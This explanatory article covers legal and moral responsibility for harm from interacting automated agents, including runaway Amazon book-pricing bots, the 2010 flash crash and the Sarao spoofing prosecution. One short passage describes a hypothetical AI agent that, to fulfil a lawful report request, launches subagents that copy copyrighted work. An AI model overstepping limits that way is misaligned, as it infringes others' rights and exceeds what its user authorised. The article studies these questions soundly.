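# Responsibility for Harm from Interacting Automated Agents That Each Followed Their Rules

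## How agents that follow their rules can cause harm together

Responsibility for harm from interacting automated agents is a problem in law and moral philosophy. It arises when several programs, each doing what its owner set it to do, together cause a loss that none would have caused alone. An agent here is any program that acts on its own within limits that people set, from a pricing formula to an AI system that plans and uses tools. Its operator is the person or firm it acts for. Emergent harm is harm that results from the interaction between agents rather than from any single agent. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes while trading programs dealt with one another. Pricing software, aircraft and power grids have led to similar disputes, in which the injured party wants to know who is responsible and the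 firms involved can often reply that their programs worked as intended.

### Two sellers and a textbook

In 2011, a researcher in the Berkeley laboratory of evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book that had gone out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen reloaded the page for days and worked out that both sellers of the new copies used programs to set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

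Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy. If so, with its long record of good feedback, it could list the book, wait for an order, and then buy profnath's copy to fill it, so it would have to charge well above profnath's price.

One full round multiplies the price by both factors:

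0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After *n* rounds the price is therefore 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value, so it grows about 27 percent a round and doubles roughly every three days. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed at that point. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. If both sellers had left their programs running unchanged from there, the price would have returned to $23.7 million in 51 daily rounds.

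Each formula produces a stable price when the competitor's price is fixed. If a human seller holds a price of $40, profnath's program goes to $39.93 and stays there, and bordeebook's does the same at $50.82. Two sellers who both used profnath's formula would lower their prices by about a third of a percent a round, while two who both used bordeebook's would raise them by 61 percent a round. Whether a formula is dangerous therefore depends on how competitors set their prices, which a seller cannot learn from its own code.

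As Eisen noted, prices run away whenever the product of the two factors exceeds 1. With profnath's factor fixed, prices would rise slowly if bordeebook's markup were 0.2 percent and fall slowly if it were 0.1 percent. The actual product was far above 1, so stopping the climb by changing one seller's factor would have meant cutting it by about 21 percent. Eisen remarked that neither program had a built-in "sanity check" on its prices. A maximum of $500 in either program would have been a much simpler fix and would have stopped both prices from climbing.

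### Three meanings of "followed its rules"

An operator who says in its defense that its agent followed the rules may mean that the program ran as written, that the operator kept to the rules of the shared setting, or that nobody broke the law. The rules of the shared setting, such as a marketplace's terms or an exchange's rulebook, come from the system operator, which is whoever designs or runs that setting. People switch between these three meanings, but a case can satisfy one and fail another.

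The two pricing programs ran exactly as written, but bordeebook may still have broken the marketplace's terms if, as Eisen guessed, it was advertising a book it did not have. A trading firm can exceed an exchange's private limit on the number of orders without committing an offense. And a spoofing program, which misleads other traders by placing orders that its owner intends to cancel, may run without error while its owner breaks the law.

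The defense that a program ran as written is harder to assess with newer agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a comprehensive report on market trends. To get the material, the agent launches subordinate agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted work. The agent was pursuing a lawful instruction, but the copying was still infringement. A pricing formula dictates each output, so one can check whether the program obeyed it. The request for a report leaves the choice of means open, so there is much less to check the agent's conduct against.

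Legality can also depend on what other people do. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) uses two Dutch rulings as examples. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. When a third joined a lawful pair, the Dutch Supreme Court held in 1948 that each of the three was entirely responsible, because any of them could easily have put the matter right. Boats on the river Merwede could moor three abreast. When a fourth tied up alongside, the same court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to undo the situation. In both cases, the first two cyclists and the first three boats had been within the rules until another joined them.

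### What a claimant has to prove

Someone seeking compensation for unintended harm usually sues in negligence if no contract settles the matter. In common-law countries the claim has five elements. First, the defendant owed the victim a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm people in the victim's position. Second, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Third, the breach was a factual cause of the harm. Courts ordinarily decide this by the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Fourth, the breach was a legal cause ("proximate cause" in American law), meaning that the harm was close enough to it, and usually foreseeable enough, for the law to attach liability. Fifth, the victim suffered damage, which is a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

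The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored group of English lawyers, concluded that for the most part AI does not upset this scheme. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the drafters saw no particular difficulty in general with the but-for test. The Law Gazette highlighted a passage saying that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants have to prove causation and autonomous systems made the decisions. The barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court points out in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that few cases have reached the courts, so the statement is more a forecast than a record. It also leaves out competition claims, according to the law firm Stevens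 & Bolton, and most disputes over pricing programs are competition claims.

A lawsuit over the textbook would have failed immediately because nobody bought the book, so there was no damage. But suppose an insurer's program had used the Amazon listings to value a burnt library copy and paid out $2.8 million, and the insurer had then sued both sellers.

The damage is now clear. Duty is doubtful, because English and American courts are reluctant to find that a business must protect strangers from purely financial loss. Duty would be fairly easy to establish if the two programs had been steering vehicles and injured someone. Breach is harder to show than it seems, because undercutting a rival by a sixth of a percent is not careless, and neither is adding a margin to a supplier's price. The insurer would have to argue that the carelessness lay in the lack of a price ceiling or the failure to check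 the prices for weeks. Some evidence supports that argument. Eisen learned as he watched that Amazon's retailers were increasingly using such programs and that companies sold them as a service, so a seller in 2011 had reason to expect another program on the other side.

That fact also bears on legal causation. Bordeebook could not have foreseen the number 0.9983, but it could perhaps have foreseen that some rival's price would move in response to its own. The case may depend on how general a description of the harm the court accepts as "foreseeable". Harm to an insurer that relies on an absurd listing is even more remote.

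Factual causation is easy to establish with only these two sellers. The price would not have climbed if either program had been removed or given a price ceiling, so both sellers pass the but-for test. The test fails when many agents contribute to the harm in the same way. If ten more sellers ran profnath's formula against bordeebook, and bordeebook marked up from any of them, removing one undercutter would change nothing because the others would keep the loop going. Each of the eleven undercutters could truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway. Courts have looser causal tests for such situations.

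Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, the insurer would not have to argue about breach. Britain's main strict liability statute covers defective products, but according to Burges Salmon's summary, the drafters doubt that pure software counts as "goods" under it. Even if it did, a court would have to find a program defective even though it did exactly what its maker described.

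### Causing, deserving blame, answering and paying

"Who was responsible?" combines at least four questions: who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who owes an explanation, and who has to pay. Each question may have a different person as its answer. A seller who uses bordeebook's formula with no ceiling, but happens to compete only with humans, is as careless as bordeebook was but has caused no harm. An employer has to pay for an employee's careless driving on the job even if the employer wasn't careless. In one of Floridi's examples, the operator of a nuclear plant has to pay for damage from the plant even if it can prove its innocence.

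Being answerable is the least demanding of the four. The owner of a program can owe the public an account of what it was for and who was watching it, whatever a court later decides about compensation. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, holds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of compensation. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, distinguishes a moral duty to compensate from a legal one, which depends on a country's statutes.

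### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Thompson (1980) had described the underlying difficulty more than two decades earlier, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He observed that so many people contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible, and he called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses were to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole body, and he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person had helped cause the outcome, and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

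In a later restatement, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse that the eleven undercutters would use, that if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. Anyone who accepts it from one person must accept it from all the others, which leaves nobody responsible for something that people plainly did. He is nearly as strict about ignorance. He holds executives responsible for a subordinate's mistake they didn't foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable and they should have known it. But he concedes that the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed the sum of the individual faults. For the rest, he looks to the people able to redesign the organization, and he wants named overseers to watch for structural defects. His account is about organizations, though, which have superiors and personnel files. Profnath and bordeebook had only a marketplace in common,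 so his approach would point to Amazon as the party with power over the structure.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), tied responsibility for a machine's actions to control over them. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, we hold the operator responsible, because the manual told the operator what the machine would do. If it departs from the specification, we hold the manufacturer responsible. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined an elevator system that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the system had changed its own parameters in use, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a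 growing class of machine actions to be justly held responsible for them. Since society will not give up such machines, he argued, it faces a responsibility gap that traditional concepts cannot close.

Taken strictly, Matthias's argument does not cover the textbook case. Those programs learned nothing and followed their specifications, so by his scheme the operators were responsible. Yet the sellers had lost control in another way. Each could predict what its program would do with any given input, but not what that input would be, because it came from the other's program. Matthias says that designers of learning machines hand part of their control over to the environment. When the environment consists of other people's programs, this can happen even with a program that only does a single multiplication.

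In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales warned of cases in which no person is liable for what an AI system does, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

Floridi proposes assigning responsibility without looking for fault, because he notes that intentions do not add up across people. If Alice means to do *a*, Bob means to do *b*, and the two acts together cause a disaster, it does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause it. An ethics that starts from intention will then find nobody responsible. Floridi instead starts from the harm, identifies the network of agents that caused it, and holds every one of them fully responsible by default. An agent can avoid responsibility by showing that it was not involved, and Floridi accepts, because of the Dutch boats case, that shares may sometimes differ. If everyone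 knows the rule in advance, each has a reason to be careful and to press the others to be careful. Under this rule, Profnath and bordeebook would each have had a reason to cap its prices.

Floridi admits that this can be unfair to someone who could not have prevented the harm. He also admits that it may frighten people out of useful activity, which he would address with incentives and insurance. A more practical difficulty is identifying the network, which Floridi calls conceptually uncontroversial but challenging in practice and sometimes impossible. Eisen spent a few days reloading a web page to do this for two booksellers. In a market with thousands of programs, identifying the network takes most of the effort of assigning responsibility.

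Königs doubts that the responsibility gap is much of a problem. He argues that nobody can seriously believe that a machine's autonomy excuses people who were reckless, negligent or malicious with it. Any gaps would arise only where everyone took due care, and he finds that defenders of the idea have never specified those situations. He adds that such gaps would not encourage carelessness, because careless people would still face blame, damages and punishment. Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position is unstable, because calling something a gap in responsibility implies that something is missing, and one cannot then treat it as unimportant. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept itself is defective and proposes splitting it into gaps in knowledge and misalignments of control.

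Königs treats the problem of many hands as separate, but expects some of his findings to carry over. They do in the textbook example, where two sellers who check nothing for weeks have been careless, so there is no responsibility gap. But his argument needs a standard of due care that each person can meet alone, and when agents interact, how much care is enough depends on what everyone else is running. A firm may test its program against every rival it knows of and encounter a new one the next day. Königs could answer that the firm is then blameless but that it may still be fair to make it pay, since he allows for compensation without blame. The victim would then be compensated, but a court would still need a way to decide which of several blameless firms should pay.

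A recent theorem sharpens the choice between these positions. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) consider four conditions on any scheme that assigns responsibility to individual agents: an agent bears a share only if it causally contributed, no share exceeds what the agent could foresee, someone bears more than a trivial share, and the shares account for the whole outcome. They proved that within their model no scheme can meet all four once the AI agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold and people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. The theorem does not cover the bookselling loop, which had no human in it until profnath noticed, but there too, shares limited to what each party could foresee may not add up to the whole harm. Floridi in effect gives up the foresight limit, while Königs can accept an outcome that is not fully assigned to anyone. Tibebu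 and Shemtaga point to joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the entire loss from any one of several wrongdoers and leaves the wrongdoers to settle the shares among themselves.

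## How investigators reconstructed the 2010 flash crash

Between 3 and 6 May 2010, more than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on an index of 500 large American companies. On the afternoon of 6 May, the contract's price fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes, and share prices fell with it. Investigators then had to work out what the programs trading for thousands of accounts were set to do and how each one's trades changed what the others did, as Eisen had done for two booksellers.

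The crash had spread from one market into another, so two agencies investigated it: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. On 18 May their staffs issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), with a note that the commissions themselves had expressed no view on it. The full findings, dated 30 September, form the core of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and later accounts either build on them or dispute them. According to the investment magazine ai-CIO, a team of twenty went through trading records millisecond by millisecond and interviewed dozens of high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and hold positions only briefly.

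The two most important products were E-mini futures contracts and shares in a fund called SPY. Both track the S&P 500 index, so their prices should move together. An E-mini contract is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that day, and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which CME Group runs. SPY shares trade on the stock exchanges. When a gap opens between the two prices, arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which spreads a fall in Chicago to New York.

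### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Bad news about European government debt had unsettled traders all day before the crash, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. The CFTC staff report tracked liquidity, the volume of standing orders near the current price. Standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in the shares it held. The staff did not name the seller, but Reuters' *Single U.S. trade helped spark May’s flash crash* (2010) identified it from internal CME documents as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas-based money manager. The group sold through an algorithm that targeted 9 percent of the market's total volume over the previous minute and, by the staff's account, did so without regard to price or time. The sale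 was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

The seller had made a similar sale within the previous twelve months, using a combination of manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes for the same number on 6 May.

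High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they ever hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all, a third of the market's volume. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs who bought it sold SPY or baskets of shares at the same time, and SPY fell by about as much.

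Then buyers who wanted to keep the contracts became scarce, and the high-frequency traders began buying from and reselling to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect. The price dropped a further 1.7 percent in those seconds. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The market had just traded some 55,000 contracts in fourteen seconds, a pace that would have used up those orders in less than a third of a second.

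At that moment the exchange's circuit breaker, an automatic rule that pauses a system when some measured quantity moves too far too fast, stopped trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level. In a thin market, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a chain of these orders would move the E-mini outside its permitted range of six index points in either direction, the exchange's computers stop matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the restarting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb. The algorithm kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

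The worst prices of the day came after this, in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that a person could assess the situation. Many of those systems paused at about the same time. Staff then had to consider whether their data was wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew from the market.

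Market makers on the stock exchanges had a duty to keep quoting prices to buy and sell. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty with a "stub quote," a price so far from the market that nobody was expected to accept it. Once the real orders were gone, orders to sell at the best available price were matched with stub quotes, and some shares sold for a penny. Some buyers paid $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

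### Why the sale sped up as buyers disappeared

Traders often sell a fixed share of the market's volume to avoid disturbing the price, which means selling more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. This works as long as volume is a fair measure of how many contracts other people want to own. On 6 May it was not, because much of the volume came from trading in contracts that nobody wanted to keep.

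Some simple arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose that everyone else's ordinary business comes to *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *R* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If *V* is the market's total volume in a given minute, then

*V*(this minute) = *B* + 0.09 × *R* × *V*(last minute)

With *B* at an invented 20,000 contracts, and volume starting at that level, the algorithm's own sales develop as follows.

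| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Rate it settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,962 | 1,977 | 1,978 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,610 | 2,975 | 3,139 | 3,273 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 3,420 | 4,878 | 6,190 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 3,744 | 5,844 | 8,111 | none |

The booksellers' prices kept rising because the product of their two factors exceeded 1. The corresponding product here is 0.09 × *R*, which exceeds 1 when each contract changes hands a little more than eleven times. If contracts change hands less often than that, the sale speeds up and then levels off; otherwise it keeps accelerating until the order is complete or something interrupts it. The number of people who want to own E-minis for longer than a minute is the same in every row of the table. They have to absorb 1,978 contracts in the fourth minute in one case and 8,111 in another,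 and they will buy them only at a lower price.

The published figures are not enough to determine the true value of *R*. Trading between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 suggests how high such a number could go, since high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. Neither kind of program would have produced the loop alone. The resales would not have sped up an algorithm that sold at a steady rate per minute, and if the seller had stayed out of the market, there would have been no sale for them to speed up.

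The model leaves out price and assumes that the algorithm met its target every minute. The figures in the staff's account cast some doubt on that assumption. If high-frequency traders' 140,000 contracts were a third of the volume between 2:41 and 2:44, the whole market traded about 420,000 in those minutes. The algorithm sold about 35,000 over the thirteen minutes from 2:32 to 2:45. That is 8.3 percent of 420,000, and the share would be lower if trading in the other ten minutes were counted. The algorithm then sold the remaining 40,000 in six or seven minutes, while the price was rising. So the loop may have been real but weaker during the price decline than a reader of the staff's summary would suppose.

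### Trigger, lessons and minor factors

In their summary, the staff did not accuse any participant of breaking a rule. They described the large sale as the event that began the sequence, but used the word "trigger" in a general lesson, that automatic execution of a large order in a stressed market can trigger extreme price movements, especially if the algorithm ignores price. They also concluded from the loop that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of liquidity.

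The staff also concluded from the firms' pauses that one firm's withdrawal hardly matters to a market, but if many firms withdraw at once, nobody is left to trade with. They still praised CME's five-second pause and soon helped extend circuit breakers to individual shares. CME's pause stopped every E-mini trader at once and kept the order book open for new orders, while the firms' private pauses, each an ordinary precaution, removed buyers from a market that was still running.

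Some people blamed the New York Stock Exchange's practice of slowing trade in volatile shares, or the decision of rival exchanges to stop sending orders to one of its sister markets. The staff investigated both and gave neither a major role in the crash. They also concluded that late price data made traders more uncertain but was not the primary cause. ai-CIO thought this too lenient, and complained that the staff mentioned the New York exchange's delayed and inaccurate quotes only briefly and did not criticize the exchanges harshly.

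Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, stated both halves of the staff's position in *Crash Cart* (2010), writing that there was "no one culprit" and then that the markets "went into shock" when one firm started its program. Two weeks later he told ai-CIO that the sale was one domino that fell no harder than the others but happened to fall first. Being first matters for the chronology, but it is a weak reason for assigning a larger share of responsibility, because the sale would have met a different response on a calmer day or among different programs.

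### The objections of the seller, the exchange and Nanex

Waddell & Reed began defending itself during the investigation. In a statement printed in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said that its trades made up about 1 percent of the day's volume, that the market normally absorbs orders of that size easily, and that it believed some 250 firms were trading E-minis during the sell-off.

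On the day the SEC and CFTC released their report, CME Group (2010) defended its customer and itself. It said its markets had "functioned properly" and its safeguards had "operated as designed." It also said that the orders were a genuine hedge, and that both the orders and the way the seller entered them were legitimate and consistent with market practice. By CME's figures, the sale made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while it was under way. It made up less than 5 percent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and more than half of it took place while the market was rallying.

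The last of these figures is the staff's own, even though together they seem to contradict the staff's account. If the algorithm had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, then 40,000 were left, or 53 percent of the order. The disagreement is about which total to compare the sale with. Most of the volume on 6 May came from firms taking positions and dropping them within moments, which does not use up buyers as a sale by a long-term holder does. The staff therefore also counted net sales by "fundamental" traders, those who end the day with a substantially larger or smaller position. From 2:32 to 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Waddell & Reed's 35,000 contracts were about 44 percent of 80,000. Both this figure and 1.3 percent are correct shares of the selling, because they use different totals.

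The net figures can't establish that there would have been enough buyers without the sale. Subtracting its 35,000 contracts leaves about 45,000 sold by fundamental sellers, fewer than the 50,000 that fundamental buyers took. But some of those buyers presumably came in because the price had fallen, and they might not have bought if the sale had not happened.

Nanex, a firm that sells market data, raised the most persistent objections. According to *HFT quote bombardment blamed for flash crash in May*, it first argued that high-frequency traders had deliberately flooded the exchanges with quotes to overwhelm their systems. After the staff report, Waddell & Reed gave Nanex records of its own trades, which ai-CIO says Barclays certified as authentic. Nanex concluded from them that the algorithm had been careful, that it stopped completely when prices fell sharply, and that most of its selling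 came after the crash. It blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and then sold 2,000 or more at a time as fast as they could. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that Nanex's chief executive, Eric Hunsader, called the fund's algorithm a red herring.

A follow-up by ai-CIO described the role of Barclays Capital, which the staff had left out. Waddell & Reed was not a member of the exchange and could not trade there directly, so Barclays handled the sale as its broker, using Barclays' own algorithm. People close to the trade said that the algorithm had handled much larger orders many times without trouble. A CFTC spokesman replied that the investigators had interviewed both the seller and the broker about the algorithm and were confident of their description. He would not say whether they had interviewed the Barclays engineers responsible for it.

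CME's 5 percent figure is evidence about whether the algorithm took account of price. A program that aims for 9 percent of the previous minute's volume will fall below 9 percent of the current minute's whenever volume is growing. For that lag alone to bring its share under 5 percent, volume would have had to grow by about 80 percent every minute, or nearly eightfold over three and a half minutes, which is possible in a crash. If volume grew more slowly, the algorithm was limiting its sales, as Nanex said. The case that the seller was careless depends largely on the claim that it chose a program that would sell at any price.

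### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used CME's confidential records of every trade in the June E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each buyer and seller. The traders had no official labels such as "market maker," so the researchers sorted the accounts by behavior. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, if its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5 percent of its volume, and if its position during the day stayed within a much narrower limit around its end-of-day position. They labeled the sixteen most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They used only data from 3 to 5 May to sort the accounts, so an account's behavior during the crash could not affect its group.

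Sixteen of more than 15,000 accounts had been doing about a third of all trading. On 6 May their share fell slightly, from 34 to 29 percent. Their combined position never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The Market Makers' combined position never exceeded 1,500, and the two groups together stayed below 6,000, while the sale was for 75,000. These position limits fit well with an earlier economic model of how a market can crash without bad news. In that model, when sudden selling exceeds what intermediaries are willing to hold, further buyers appear only once the price has dropped enough to attract them.

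To see whether traders' behavior changed during the crash, the researchers measured second by second how each group's holdings moved with the price. Market Makers tended to buy as the price fell and sell as it rose, but this relationship changed during the crash. High Frequency Traders tended to buy in the same seconds as the price rose, usually just ahead of a further rise, and to sell as it fell. Their pattern stayed the same during the crash.

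The finding that the trading firms did not suddenly abandon their normal practice does not clear them of fault. Shortly before the five-second pause, High Frequency Traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped significantly further. Market Makers held on to what they had bought until after the pause. A trading rule can be harmless one day and harmful another without any change to it. But the finding means a claimant would have to argue that the firms' normal practice was already careless.

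The researchers do not claim that the selling caused the fall, because prices and positions influence each other within the same second and their timestamps were no finer than one second. Their data also included only completed trades, not cancelled orders, so they could not have detected spoofing. Spoofing became an issue in 2015, when American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over orders he had placed on the day of the crash.

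The paper by Kirilenko and his three co-authors is not independent of the staff report. Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC, two of his co-authors had been contractors there, and the third had been both an employee and a contractor. The staff also based part of their account of the E-mini on an early version of the paper. The agreement between the report and the paper about high-frequency traders is therefore largely one piece of evidence.

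### Broken arbitrage and the order book

The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the trades of the large sale itself and published their analysis in 2019. Kirilenko and colleagues, who cite an earlier version, report its finding that half of the algorithm's sell orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price on offer, and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price. This contradicts Nanex's claim that the seller never submitted an order that would trade immediately against a waiting buyer. The finding does not settle how cautious the algorithm was overall, because the seller could still have been patient with the other half of its orders.

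Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that arbitrage between the E-mini in Chicago and SPY in New York may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. When arbitrage works, someone selling E-minis can in effect reach buyers in the stock market, because an arbitrageur buys the futures and sells SPY. When it fails, sellers in Chicago have only the buyers there, and the futures price can fall much further than any news would justify. If they are right, arbitrage spread the fall to shares while it worked, and its absence deepened the fall in futures.

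Kirilenko and colleagues found in the trade records that fundamental sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought in the minutes before the low. Most of the difference went to accounts that they call Opportunistic Traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time. So arbitrage was absorbing most of the excess. This can be reconciled with the previous finding if arbitrage did so for several minutes and then no longer could. The CFTC staff report supports this explanation, because the staff thought that in the last seconds prices were moving too fast for arbitrageurs to supply enough buying.

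In 2016, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin used the stream of messages to the exchanges for both the E-mini and SPY to rebuild the full order book at millisecond detail, including orders that never led to a trade. They also used a simulation. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* quotes them as saying that the crash is "sufficiently explained" by the unsettled conditions of the preceding hours together with the size and execution of the Waddell & Reed trades. They confirmed that the order book had become markedly more lopsided toward sellers in the hour before the crash. WatersTechnology took their results to mean that the charges against Sarao were probably overblown.

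Their conclusion supports the staff on the main point and contradicts Nanex. It is also hard to reconcile with CME Group's statement (2015), made after Sarao was charged, that both CME and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. The staff had found that the first liquidity crisis occurred in the E-mini at 2:41, and the second in individual shares at about 2:45. CME's claim is defensible only if "cause" refers to the European news and the day's negative market sentiment, or to the penny trades, which happened on stock exchanges under rules that CME did not write.

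Nanex and the staff disagree about the resales less than their language suggests. Both say that the fund's contracts went to fast traders who resold them aggressively into a market with few buyers, but Nanex starts its account at the resale, ten minutes later than the staff do. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's use of the word "sufficiently" doesn't settle which account is better. The large sale could have been enough to produce a crash under that afternoon's conditions, which included sixteen accounts that would pass contracts on within seconds and many firms whose systems would switch off when prices fell. To learn whether the crash would have happened without the resales, investigators would have to rerun the afternoon with different programs in the market, and they would have to assume how those programs would behave because the trading records can't show it.

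## Who was punished for the flash crash and for later crashes

American regulators never charged Waddell & Reed, the high-frequency traders or CME with causing the flash crash. The closest any exchange came to a penalty for it was a $5 million fine in September 2012, which the SEC imposed on the New York Stock Exchange for sending price data to paying customers sooner than to the public feed. That practice dated from 2008, and the SEC did not treat it as the cause of the crash. Regulators mostly responded by changing the rules, for example by banning stub quotes.

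No court appears to have ordered the fund group, a trading firm or an exchange to compensate an investor for the crash. The exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades, so someone who sold shares at half their earlier value still bore the loss. To recover it, they would have had to prove that a particular firm had wronged them.

The authorities did eventually prosecute one person for his trading that day, a Londoner whom the 2010 investigators had not mentioned.

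### Orders that moved with the price

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow, through a company with no other employees. British police arrested him on 21 April 2015, and the CFTC (2015) announced the same day that it had sued him for manipulation and spoofing. In September a grand jury approved the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015), which charged him with one count of wire fraud, ten of commodities fraud, ten of price manipulation and one of spoofing.

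James Moser oversaw the CFTC's report on the 2010 flash crash as the agency's acting chief economist. He said investigators had the entire order book from CME but did not look for spoofing because they had not considered it (Treasury & Risk, *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished*, 2015).

Sarao's main technique was to place large sell orders that other traders could see but that were priced too high to trade immediately. E-mini prices move in steps of a quarter of an index point, and traders could see the ten best prices on each side of the market. The exchange fills the cheapest sell orders first, so an order three steps above the lowest asking price is visible but cannot trade until the cheaper orders are gone. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao switched on a program that placed four to six very large sell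 orders, one step apart, usually starting three or four steps above the lowest asking price. Whenever the price changed, the program moved all the orders to keep them the same distance from the lowest asking price. Other traders and their programs compare the number of buy and sell orders to judge where the price is going, and Sarao's orders made it look as though many people wanted to sell. While the orders were in place, he typically sold contracts and bought them back at a lower price. After he switched the program off, he bought contracts and then sold them as the price recovered.

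On the twelve days that the CFTC examined closely, his layered orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with 7 for other traders' orders. He cancelled more than 99 percent of the layered orders without a trade, while other traders cancelled fewer than half of their orders of similar size.

Traders in this market routinely cancel orders and use customized software. Lawrence Harris, a finance professor who testified for Sarao, said traders cancel about 99 percent of all orders. He argued that Sarao's orders were real because anyone could have traded against them if the price had moved fast enough, and that they did not compel anyone to do anything. District Judge Purdy (2016), in *The Government of the United States of America v Navinder Singh Sarao*, found the emails more persuasive. In February 2009 Sarao had told a programmer that when he was betting on a fall he wanted to "spoof it down,"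 and he later complained of "getting hit on my spoofs all the time." According to Gandel (2016), in *Man Facing 380 Years in Jail Probably Didn't Cause the Flash Crash*, Sarao said he wanted to throw off high-frequency traders who were trying to profit from his trades.

Like the booksellers' programs, his therefore ran as written and had an effect only because other people's programs reacted to it. He differed from the booksellers in what he wanted from that reaction.

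### His share of the market on 6 May

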